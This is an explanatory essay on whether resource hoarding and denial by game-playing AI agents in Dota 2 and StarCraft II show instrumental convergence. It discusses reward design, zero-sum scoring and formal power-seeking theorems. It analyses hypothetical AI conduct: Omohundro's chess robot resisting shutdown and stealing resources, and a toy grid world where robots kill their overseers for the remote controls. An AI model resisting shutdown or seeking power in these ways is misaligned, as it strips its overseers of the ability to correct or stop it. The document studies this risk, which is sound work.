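# The objection that game agents hoard and deny only because the game's rules reward it

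## What hoarding and denial mean in games, and why they are disputed

Since the late 2010s, AI systems have learned to play complex strategy games as well as the best human players. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. The same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds a base and an army. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats the two systems as landmarks of the field. Systems of this kind gather resources and deprive their opponents of them.

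Some people who study the risks of advanced AI take this behaviour as early evidence that a capable agent will try to gain resources and keep them from rivals, almost regardless of its goal. Critics object that the games guarantee this result. In StarCraft and Dota 2, resources help a player win and one side's loss is the other's gain, so any agent that learns to win will hoard and deny. They conclude that the behaviour is not evidence about agents with other aims.

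### How an agent learns a game

Reinforcement learning improves a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent faces a situation (the state), chooses an action and receives a number (the reward), and then the cycle repeats from the next state. In games with hidden information, the agent sees only part of the state. Its policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in any situation. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable parameters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that each hero (a player's character) took in about 16,000 values at every step and had, on average, between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from.

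The agent learns to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred steps later counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. This matters for resources because the benefit of gathering them early usually comes late. A game of Dota 2 lasts roughly 20,000 steps, so even with γ at 0.999, a reward for winning at the end would count for about two billionths of its full value at the first step.

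The policy starts out close to random and changes through many small corrections. After a stretch of play, the kind of algorithm used for these games compares the return the agent got with the return it had predicted from that state. Actions that led to a better result than predicted become more likely, and the others less likely. This procedure shapes what the network tends to do, but that does not establish whether the network also comes to represent winning, or gold, as something to aim at.

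When the only reward comes at the end of a long game, the algorithm has difficulty identifying which of thousands of actions contributed to it. Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps such as gaining gold, a technique called reward shaping. Berner and colleagues wanted the policy most likely to beat professional players, but they trained it on a reward that also covered other events, including gaining gold and denying creeps. They report that these additions were important for success.

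Most of the games at issue have several agents learning at once, each with its own reward, and what happens next depends on all their actions together. Li and colleagues sort such games by how the rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, all agents share one reward. General-sum games cover the mixed cases, where agents may gain or lose together and may help each other for a while in pursuit of their own ends. One general-sum scheme is own-points scoring, which rewards each agent only for what it collects.

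Whether denial is rewarded directly depends on how the game is scored. If two agents collect coins and each agent's reward is its own coins minus its rival's, then destroying a coin the rival was about to take is worth as much as taking one. If each agent is scored only on its own coins, destroying that coin earns nothing directly. It could still help indirectly, for example if a rival with fewer coins later took fewer of the coins the agent was after.

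Agents for competitive games commonly learn by self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80 per cent of its training games and older versions in the rest. Its opponents therefore improved as it did, and any tactic that worked in training worked against players with much the same habits as its own.

### Mechanics, victory condition and reward

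People who say that "the rules" explain an agent's behaviour may mean the game's mechanics, its victory condition or the agent's reward. The mechanics fix what each object and action does, including what resources can buy. The victory condition fixes who wins. The reward is the number the agent learns from, and the agent's designers choose it, often without changing the game.

StarCraft II shows the difference between a game's mechanics, its victory condition and the reward given to an agent. Units called workers collect two resources, minerals and vespene gas, from limited deposits, and players spend them on buildings, soldiers, research and more workers. A player wins by eliminating all of the opponent's buildings, regardless of resources. Researchers choose the reward separately. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, released a version of the game for research with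 two possible rewards. One gives 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. The other is the "Blizzard score", named after the game's publisher, which adds up a player's current resources, research, units and buildings. This score rises as workers mine, falls as the player loses units or buildings, and stays the same when the player turns minerals into a soldier. It is not zero-sum, since it counts only the player's own side.

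Vinyals and colleagues trained some agents on the Blizzard score and others on wins and losses, all against the easiest of the game's built-in opponents. The mechanics and the victory condition were the same, but the agents behaved differently. Most of those trained on the score ended up leaving their first workers to mine and building nothing further. The most successful agent trained on wins and losses avoided losing by lifting its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's reach, until the 30-minute limit produced a tie. No agent of either kind won a game, so the comparison is little evidence about capable players. It does show an agent piling up resources because its reward counted them, while failing to win the game.

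*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) also tested *StarCraft II*'s reward options, using better agents that could beat the built-in opponent. Their score and winning rate still did not always rise together, especially against weak opponents. An agent trying to raise its score could pass up an attack on the enemy base and miss its best chance to win.

### Hoarding and denial in the two games

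Hoarding here means gathering or holding resources. In Dota 2 the resource is gold, which players earn largely by killing "creeps", small computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base. Gold buys items that make a player's hero stronger. The game ends when one team destroys the other's central building, the ancient, so gold, like minerals, is not part of the victory condition. In OpenAI Five, the policy gathered the gold, while a hand-written script bought most of the items.

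In StarCraft II hoarding takes the form of a growing economy: a player builds more workers and expands to new deposits, often in more dangerous parts of the map. The everyday sense of the word, a pile of unspent stock, misleads here, because skilled players keep that pile small. *Do you macro like a pro*, a study that a player posted on a StarCraft forum in 2011, drew on 2,084 ranked games. Over the first 28 minutes, players in the top league built an average of 3.7 workers a minute and those in the bottom league 1.5. Higher leagues also left less money unspent for a given income. The study turned this into a measure, the Spending Quotient:

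SQ = 35 × (0.00137 × I − ln U) + 240

I is the average rate of income and U the average unspent stock. Most players score between 0 and 100, and doubling the unspent stock at the same income lowers the score by about 24 points. Chen, Aitchison and Sweetser, in *Improving StarCraft II Player League Prediction with Macro-Level Features*, later tested the measure on several thousand players' records. It was the second most informative of the eleven features they used to predict a player's league, after the speed at which the player issues commands. The measure's inventor pointed out that it does not account for players who have a good strategic reason to save up at a given moment.

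Even a reward for collecting resources does not favour hoarding them. Vinyals and colleagues built a small practice game that scores players only on the total minerals and gas they collect within a time limit. To do well, a player must spend early income on more workers. Only the best agent of one design learned to do this. It averaged 3,978, against 6,880 for a novice-level human tester and 7,566 for a professional.

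A separate term, surplus holding, is useful for whatever an agent keeps but has no use for. A large StarCraft economy is hoarding in the broad sense, but it may involve no surplus.

Denial is an action that keeps a rival from resources or options, whether or not the agent gains them itself. Dota 2 players use the word for one particular move. According to the players' guide *How To Deny In Dota 2*, a player attacks a creep on their own side once its health is low enough and kills it before an opponent can. The opponents lose the gold and experience they would have earned for the kill. In StarCraft II, the clearest example is a raid on the opponent's workers. Workers collect all of a player's resources, so each one killed reduces the opponent's future income, but the raider doesn't gain the minerals that worker would have mined.

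### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Buying a plane ticket is usually an instrumental goal, because the buyer wants to be in another city. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, help with most final goals, so agents with little else in common will pursue them.

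The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. In a talk on the paper that March, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by its own standard and it will act to prevent it. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines, and to steal resources, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and free energy. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's own website, adds that the robot would need computing power for its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro applied these claims to systems powerful enough to foresee the effects of their actions. The abstract of the 2008 paper, on the site's page *Paper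 on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), lists a drive to use resources efficiently next to the drive to acquire them, which fits a StarCraft player who spends resources quickly better than one who hoards them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Later theorems on power-seeking formalize part of this claim. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people file tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do so.

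Defenders of the thesis acknowledge that it has limits. Bostrom accepts that an agent without easy ways to gain or use resources may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort. He says the same may hold for an agent among rivals of similar power, though the strategic complications in that case are poorly understood. Strategy games are contests of this kind. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, stresses that the claim covers most goals, not all. It also counts a strategy as convergent only if, for most goals, no alternative does better. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but buying one isn't a convergent strategy, because a $400 ticket would get them there too.

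### Three readings of the same behaviour

Both sides agree that an agent that plays StarCraft well will gather minerals and raid its opponent's workers. They disagree about why, and the disagreement shows only in what they say about agents with other goals.

On the rules-only reading, hoarding and denial in games show only that the rules or the reward favor them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a reply to Omohundro on a Utrecht University website, comes close to this view. It argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space for which its designers defined them, so the program could never pursue chess by stealing computers. The rules-only reading doesn't require so strong a claim. If it is right, we should expect agents with other goals to gather resources only where their own rules or reward favor it, and to leave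 a rival alone where the rival's loss brings them no benefit.

On the convergent reading, hoarding and denial in games are examples of behaviour that would serve most goals in most settings. StarCraft is one of many cases in which resources let an agent do more. If this reading is right, agents with quite different goals will also gather resources, including in settings that nobody designed as a contest, and will act against rivals who threaten their plans. They will also stop when it no longer helps, as in Arbital's example of a chess engine that seems protective of its pawns until giving one up leads to checkmate.

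On the habit reading, training makes a once useful behaviour persist where it no longer helps, much as evolution, in Arbital's example, left humans curious for curiosity's sake, even when a fact is not useful. An agent whose hoarding raised its reward in training would keep gathering when given a new goal, perhaps to the point of surplus holding, while an agent without that history would not. The habit should be clearest in a frozen agent, which meets changed rules without further learning. A retrained agent could lose it as it learns under the new rules.

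## The case that the rules explain the behaviour

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a paper on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the inference that critics reject. It describes agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in an environment with movable blocks. They scored points only for hiding or for finding each other, but the hiders learned to grab the blocks and lock them in place as barriers. The paper treats this as an early form of power-seeking because controlling resources gave the agents an advantage, although it wasn't their main objective.

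Critics can accept that game agents hoard and deny, and still argue that they do so only because the rules reward it. In hide-and-seek, hiders score when the seekers fail to find them, and blocks can serve as barriers that keep the seekers out, so an agent that learns to hide well will learn to use the blocks. On this view, the researchers saw only competent play. Critics say the same of gold in Dota 2 and minerals in StarCraft II. They also argue, about raids and denies, that harming an opponent in these games is the same as helping oneself.

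### Resources that buy victory

Resources lead to victory in StarCraft II and Dota 2 because the designers decided that minerals would buy soldiers and gold would buy stronger heroes, and set the prices. Nobody becomes good at either game without gathering resources.

The argument is really about evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The relevant ratio here is:

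P(the agent hoards, if resources help with most goals) / P(the agent hoards, if resources help with few goals)

An agent that plays StarCraft well will almost certainly gather resources whether or not resources help with most other goals, because the designers made them useful for winning. Watching AlphaStar expand its economy should therefore barely change anyone's confidence in instrumental convergence. Bostrom's thesis covers many goals and many situations, and a game has only one goal in one situation.

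### Rewards that add up to zero

When two players' rewards always add up to zero, the policy that maximises one player's reward also minimises the other's. This explains why an agent that learns to increase its own reward deprives its opponent of things, without any general theory about what most goals have in common.

The victory condition by itself makes only the final result zero-sum. Killing ten of an opponent's workers doesn't change the result if that opponent has already lost. An agent rewarded only for winning therefore benefits from denial only when it improves the chance of a win. Designers can also make every intermediate reward zero-sum, as OpenAI did for Dota 2.

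### Direct payment, shaping and winning

People who say a game rewards hoarding or denial "by construction" may mean different things, and the objection is stronger in some of these senses than in others.

A reward can include a term for the behaviour itself. The Blizzard score does this for hoarding, since it counts a player's current resources. An agent that piles up minerals under such a reward is doing the task its designers set, so its hoarding needs no further explanation.

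A shaped reward can encourage a behaviour that none of its terms describes, because the behaviour changes another quantity that the reward counts. For example, if the reward falls whenever an enemy gains gold, a hero benefits from driving an enemy away from the creeps, even though the designers never listed that as something to reward.

When an agent is rewarded only for winning, hoarding helps it only by making a win more likely. The agent had to learn during training that resources are useful, so its hoarding is fully instrumental. Critics can still reply that the designers made resources useful through the game's mechanics and the agent merely learned this, but they can no longer say that it hoards because it was directly rewarded for hoarding.

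The same behaviour can arise under more than one of these arrangements. OpenAI (2018), an early progress report on the company's Dota 2 agents, describes creep blocking, in which a hero stands in the way of its own creeps to slow them down. OpenAI's one-on-one agent learned this with a special reward for it, but a two-on-two agent learned it without one. Removing the special reward for a behaviour therefore doesn't remove every incentive for it, since the behaviour may still give an advantage in the game.

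### OpenAI Five's reward

OpenAI Five's reward combined direct payment with payment through shaping. Berner and colleagues list 21 entries, some paid to a single hero and others to all five heroes on a team. These are the ones that matter most for hoarding and denial:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero that gains it |
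| Spending gold on items without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | The hero that spends it |
| Killing an enemy creep (a "last hit") | About 0.4 in total | The hero that lands the blow |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | The hero that denies it |
| Losing the team's courier, which carries items from the shop | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying one of the enemy's outer towers | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |

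The gold and experience from a last hit were worth so much that the designers subtracted 0.16 to bring the total reward down to about 0.4.

The payment for gold was large. About 833 units earned a hero as much as winning did, at least at the start of a game. Later gold counted for less, because the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that shrank with time:

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

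T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.36 after 20 minutes and about 0.1 after 45 minutes, the length of an average game. Berner and colleagues introduced it because heroes become so powerful late in the game that late events would otherwise have dominated the learning.

This reward favoured gathering gold much more than keeping it. A hero kept the 0.006 per unit even if it later spent or lost the gold, and unspent gold earned nothing further. The reward therefore explains hoarding in the broad sense of gathering, but it gave the agent no reason to hold more gold than it needed.

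The weights were also chosen by people who knew the game. The team set them at the start of the project, changed them little, and aimed to reward things that human players generally agree are good. When the trained agent gathers gold and denies creeps, its behaviour partly reflects its designers' opinion about how to play. Critics can fairly say that the reward favoured this behaviour before the agent learned it.

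Shaping need not distort what an agent learns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives the condition under which extra rewards are sure to leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rose with a hero's gold, gaining 100 units would earn a bonus and losing them would take it away again, apart from a small effect of discounting, so an agent could not profit from repeatedly gaining and losing gold. Under OpenAI Five's reward, however, a hero that gained 100 units and lost them again had earned 0.6 in reward, although its position had not improved. Berner and colleagues say that they modelled their reward loosely on potentials and that the guarantee does not apply. The best policy under their reward could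 therefore gather more gold than winning requires.

It is less clear whether the trained agent did so. The version OpenAI described in June 2018 had won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team in the 99th percentile of players, yet a professional commentator judged its last-hitting to be about average. The agent often passed up gold to group its heroes and attack towers. OpenAI took this as a sign of long-term planning, but the published reward weights allow a simpler explanation. Destroying an outer tower gave each of the five heroes a reward of 2.25, or 11.25 in all, as much as 28 last hits. If those weights already applied in 2018, an agent that left creeps alone to attack a tower was pursuing the larger reward.

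### How the subtraction paid for denial

The designers then made the whole reward zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. OpenAI said in 2018 that it did this "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations". In training, both teams were usually copies of the same policy. Without the subtraction, two teams that left each other alone and collected gold might both have scored well. The report doesn't compare the agents with a version trained without the subtraction, so this is evidence of what the designers expected, not of what the agents would have done.

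The subtraction gives agents a reason to deny even without a direct reward for denying. Suppose an enemy hero is about to make a last hit worth 0.4. The last hit would raise the enemy team's average by 0.4 / 5 = 0.08 and so lower the reward of each of the five heroes on the agent's team by 0.08. Preventing it therefore saves the team 0.4. A hero that prevents it by denying the creep also gets the direct reward of 0.15, so the deny is worth 0.55 to the team, and nearly three quarters of this comes from the subtraction.

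The courier shows even more clearly how every penalty the designers wrote for one team also rewards the other. The reward function has no entry for killing the enemy's courier, but losing it lowers every enemy hero's reward by 2. The enemy average therefore falls by 2, and each hero on the attacking team gains 2. The team's total gain of 10 equals the reward for 25 last hits.

The agents learned to deprive their opponents in ways that went well beyond denying creeps. After several days of training, they regularly tried to steal bounty runes, which give gold to whoever picks them up. They also repeatedly gave up their own safest part of the map to control the enemy's safest part, a strategy that professional players had come to favour. Since the agents were rewarded for the enemy's losses at every step, this behaviour doesn't help show that agents without such a reward would do the same.

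### The arithmetic of denial

How much a player gains from denial depends on the scoring scheme and the number of rivals. Suppose a player can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. If only the player's own points count, this lowers the player's score by 1. If the score is the player's points minus a single rival's, it raises the score by 2. With four rivals and a score equal to the player's points minus the rivals' average, that average falls by only 0.75, so the player's score falls by 0.25.

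| Scoring scheme | Attacker | Victim | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Own points minus the one rival's | +2 | −2 | No bystanders |
| Own points minus the average of four rivals | −0.25 | −2.75 | +1 |

The last row is still zero-sum, since the three bystanders' gains balance the losses of the attacker and the victim. In general, if an attacker with n rivals loses c and the victim loses d, the attacker gains overall only if d is more than n times c. A zero-sum score therefore gives a reliable reason to harm a rival only when there is just one rival.

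Dota 2 has ten heroes but only two sides, and how far a hero shares its teammates' rewards decides which arithmetic applies to it. Suppose a hero gives up 1 point so that an enemy hero loses 3. The subtraction returns 3 / 5 = 0.6 to that hero, which leaves it 0.4 worse off, while each of its four teammates gains 0.6. The team as a whole gains 2. Berner and colleagues controlled this with a setting they called team spirit, τ, which mixes a hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

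rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0.3, the lowest value in OpenAI Five's training, the sacrifice would reduce the hero's reward by 0.16. At τ = 1, where the training ended, it would increase that reward by 0.4. The sacrifice benefits the hero only when τ is above 0.5. So even under this zero-sum reward, some acts of denial became worthwhile for the hero only once the designers had made it share more of its team's results.

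With three or more separate players, agents can fail to learn even a profitable attack. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied small three-player games with a fixed total payoff. In one, called Matching, each player picks one of two actions. If one player picks differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the other two get half each. If all three match, each gets a third. The researchers fixed one player's action and let the other two learn. The learners could have both chosen the opposite action, shut out the fixed player and taken half each. Unless they started with this solution, they learned to copy the fixed player and settled for a third. A learner that switched first risked being the odd one out and getting nothing.

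Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a situation in which two players would do better by cooperating against a third, but each has a reason not to. They found one in 54 per cent of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games. The games were tiny and the learners simple, so the results are weak evidence of how a strong agent would behave in a complex game. But they do show that a zero-sum score automatically leads to denial only when a game has two sides.

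### Which games researchers study

Most of the famous results come from games of pure conflict, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft among the best-known achievements of multi-agent research, and all of them are games of this kind. To measure the tendency more broadly, the paper sorted studies by keyword and counted citations. About 10 to 15 per cent of the citations that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers made to multi-agent work went to studies of conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. The paper describes the keyword method as a rough proxy.

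Researchers had practical reasons for choosing two-player zero-sum games. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a game gives a clear measure of success, because the program either beats a human expert or it doesn't. The game also has a strategy that guarantees a player a certain result whatever the opponent does, so an agent need not adapt to its particular opponent. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that these games are more dramatic, with a winner and a loser, and provide a natural series of stronger opponents to train against.

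Pure conflict is rare among possible games. If two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player almost always creates a pair who could gain by working together. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs, and few had a total payoff that was close to constant across outcomes.

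Critics argue that many examples of agents hoarding resources and denying them to opponents are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than they seem. If people build games around scarce resources and opposed sides, and researchers then choose the most competitive ones, the examples mainly reflect those choices and are not independent tests.

The counts of possible games don't support the argument much further than that, because they treat every arrangement of payoffs as equally likely, and real situations are not. Competition for land, money or computing power may be common even if it would be rare among randomly drawn games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* states a belief that pure conflict is rare in the real world, but does not measure how rare it is. Many real situations also mix common and opposed interests, which leaves room for denial as well as cooperation.

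### A dispute over Civilization IV

People interested in AI risk debated online whether examples from competitive games should count as instrumental convergence at all. One participant had written a definition of corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to let people correct or stop it, and wanted a real case to test it on. The participant offered $100 for an example of instrumental convergence that was surprising, natural and reproducible, and ruled out one from Civilization IV, a strategy game about building an empire, as unsurprising.

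The person offering the money explained that taking over the world is the intended way to win Civilization IV. They wanted a task with a correct solution that does not involve gaining as much power as possible. Their example was an AI that is asked to duplicate a strawberry and takes over the world to do it. Another participant agreed that conquest in Civilization is not even an instrumental goal, but "just the actual goal".

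A third participant objected that a theory should first pass the ordinary tests, which are the unsurprising ones. This participant also disputed the description of the game, since conquest is not the victory condition in at least the later versions, Civilization V and VI. The example did not have to be about conquest, since players also gather gold, food and science, none of which is the goal of the game. AlphaStar's gathering of resources would work equally well. The money went to someone who had changed the chess engine Stockfish so that it valued advancing its king.

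The objector was right that gathering gold in Civilization is an instrumental goal, even if an unsurprising one. The case illustrates the convergence thesis well, but it gives a doubter no reason to accept the thesis, because someone who thinks that resources help with only a few goals would also have expected a good Civilization player to gather gold. A better test would have been one participant's guess that two StarCraft agents rewarded only for gathering resources would end up fighting for control of the map.

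### What critics need not deny

Someone who accepts the whole objection can still believe that AI agents outside games will hoard. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) helps to show why in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law.

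The objection about games contradicts neither claim. It concerns what the behaviour of game agents can show, and both claims could be true even if no game had ever provided evidence for them. Thorstad makes a different criticism, that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence, including the formal theorems, do not establish that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A person could accept or reject that criticism whatever they think of the game evidence.

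Critics do not have to say that denial occurs only under zero-sum scores. In Gathering, agents collect apples and are scored only on their own points, so the zero-sum form of the objection does not apply to their behaviour there. Critics may also expect hoarding outside games, in any task that rewards it. They disagree with defenders of the convergent reading about how many such tasks there are, and a game whose designers made resources the way to win cannot settle that disagreement.

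## The case that the behaviour serves almost any goal

Defenders of the convergent reading can accept nearly all of the rules-only case, including that StarCraft's designers made minerals the way to win. Convergence concerns what happens when the goal changes and the mechanics stay the same. If most goals someone could give an agent in StarCraft would also make minerals worth gathering, then the behaviour is both rewarded by the rules and convergent. The dispute is therefore about how many goals make the behaviour worthwhile.

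Suppose a designer keeps StarCraft's map, units and prices but changes what the agent is rewarded for. An agent rewarded for seeing every corner of the map would do better with scouts, which it needs minerals to build, and one rewarded for spelling a word in buildings would need minerals for every letter. An agent rewarded for leaving everything as it was at the start would have no use for minerals. According to the convergent reading, goals like the last one are a small minority.

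An online post, *Toy model*, makes a similar comparison without training any agents. Robots with four different goals share a small grid world with boxes, a marked square and two human-like overseers, who hold remote controls that can switch a robot off or change its goal. One robot gains from every box pushed onto the square, one has the opposite goal, one wants a single box there, and the last wants to keep the overseers safe. When all four are present and the overseers sometimes press buttons at random, the first three would kill both overseers for their remote controls, and the fourth would kill one to protect the other. According to the post, simple versions of this world support convergence only mildly because so much depends on the details, but the case grows stronger as the world becomes richer and more competitive.

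### POWER

If an argument relies on a few hand-picked goals, critics can object that the goals were chosen to fit its conclusion. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead count across all possible goals. They use a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. They keep the states and actions fixed, treat each way of assigning rewards as a goal, and ask which actions would be best across the many possible assignments.

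They first measure how much an agent can do from a given state. For a reward function R, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest return that any policy can get from state s with discount factor γ. POWER averages this over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

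If each state's reward is drawn independently from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

POWER depends on D, the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in D rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore shuffled rewards among states to get a claim that does not rest on one choice of D.

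### Counting shuffled goals

A permutation of a reward function keeps the same rewards but changes which state gets which. A function's orbit is the set of all its permutations. Turner and colleagues call one action at least as good as another "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations favour the first as favour the second. "Most" therefore means at least half of the permutations in each orbit, leaving out ties and counting each permutation equally.

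Their theorem compares two actions, a and b, that lead into separate regions. Suppose the agent's possible futures after a include a copy of its possible futures after b, so that swapping the labels of some states turns every future after b into one after a. Then a is optimal for most reward functions, and for most of them it also leads to at least as much POWER as b. The proof takes each reward function that makes b strictly better and swaps its rewards in the same way as the labels, which gives a function that makes a strictly better. Different functions have different partners, so those that favour b cannot outnumber those that favour a.

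A second version of the theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Only the states where such an agent finally settles affect that average, so the time it takes to reach them does not matter.

The following example uses this second version. An agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, L. The right branch leads to a room with three doors, which open onto the end states A, B and C. The agent stays for ever wherever it ends up, and the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Going left is best only if L has the highest of the four rewards. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so this has a probability of 1/4, and going right is best with probability 3/4. The POWER of L is 1/2 and that of the room is also 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (The two figures of 3/4 measure different things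 and agree by coincidence.)

Counting permutations gives the same answer without assuming uniform rewards. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, to the four end states. The highest reward is at L in 6 of them and behind one of the three doors in the other 18.

A goal that reverses the result is easy to write down. If L gets the 0.9 and A, B and C share the other three rewards, the agent should go left, since none of the doors leads to anything as good. If designers chose goals of this kind nine times in ten, agents would go left nine times in ten, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every permutation equal weight, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward.

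The definitions also don't imply that optimal agents seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3 because the first is a detour for most goals.

They also apply their results to Pac-Man, in which ghosts hunt the player through a maze, with the game's score removed. When a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, dying leads at once to a single "game over" state, while going right leaves thousands of outcomes reachable. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward therefore does best by avoiding the ghost, although few of these functions resemble Pac-Man's score. The convergent reading depends on claims of this kind, in which the mechanics come from a real game but the goal does not.

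### Agents that fall short of optimal

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned strong policies, but almost certainly not optimal ones. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument applies even to agents that don't choose optimally, as long as changing an agent's settings can redirect its choices. They call this property retargetability.

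A decision procedure takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of the settings reliably switches its preference from the first set to the second. If n permutations do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. At the fork, n is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

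In their version of Pac-Man, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility chooses death in two of them and fruit in four. A procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only when the number is 1 is also retargetable, though it maximises nothing. A procedure that always picks death is not retargetable.

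Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure from a temple. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the reward. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that different rewards probably would send it to different rooms. Far more of the game's possible screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so an algorithm that can reach them will leave the room under most rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward can more easily change what they do. If so, the tendency should strengthen as agents improve.

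In a small mineral-collecting game that Vinyals and colleagues built, only the best agent of one design learned to spend early income on more workers. This is weak support for the claim that the behaviour serves almost any goal, because the game scores agents on minerals, which extra workers help collect.

The result does not apply to an agent whose choices no change of reward could redirect. It is also weaker when the settings redirect only the agent's immediate actions, such as which way it first steps, rather than the final outcome.

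### When taking resources is the best plan

Resources do not appear in either theorem. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, with γ close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate them at the expense of other agents. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) includes resources in the model itself.

The model divides a universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions require resources, some use them up and some produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of one term for each region's final state, and it follows whichever strategy gives the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's state doesn't affect the total. A StarCraft player who wants only to win is indifferent, in roughly this sense, to whether a mineral field is full or empty.

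Their main theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Every optimal strategy takes resources from that region if three conditions hold:

1. The region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that gives back whatever resources it uses and yields something extra, as solar panels eventually repay the energy spent on making them.
2. The agent can carry out these actions with resources that its plans elsewhere leave free.
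3. The extra resources are enough for a plan elsewhere that does better than the best plan without them.

The proof is that the agent loses nothing it values by taking from the region, and if it leaves the region alone, it must follow the worse plan. If the agent cares somewhat about the region, the result still holds as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region.

Their toy example is a universe of cells, each marked 0, 1 or X. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X, while flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. If the agent is indifferent to one region of m cells, and at least m cells elsewhere start at 0, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in that region, or all but one.

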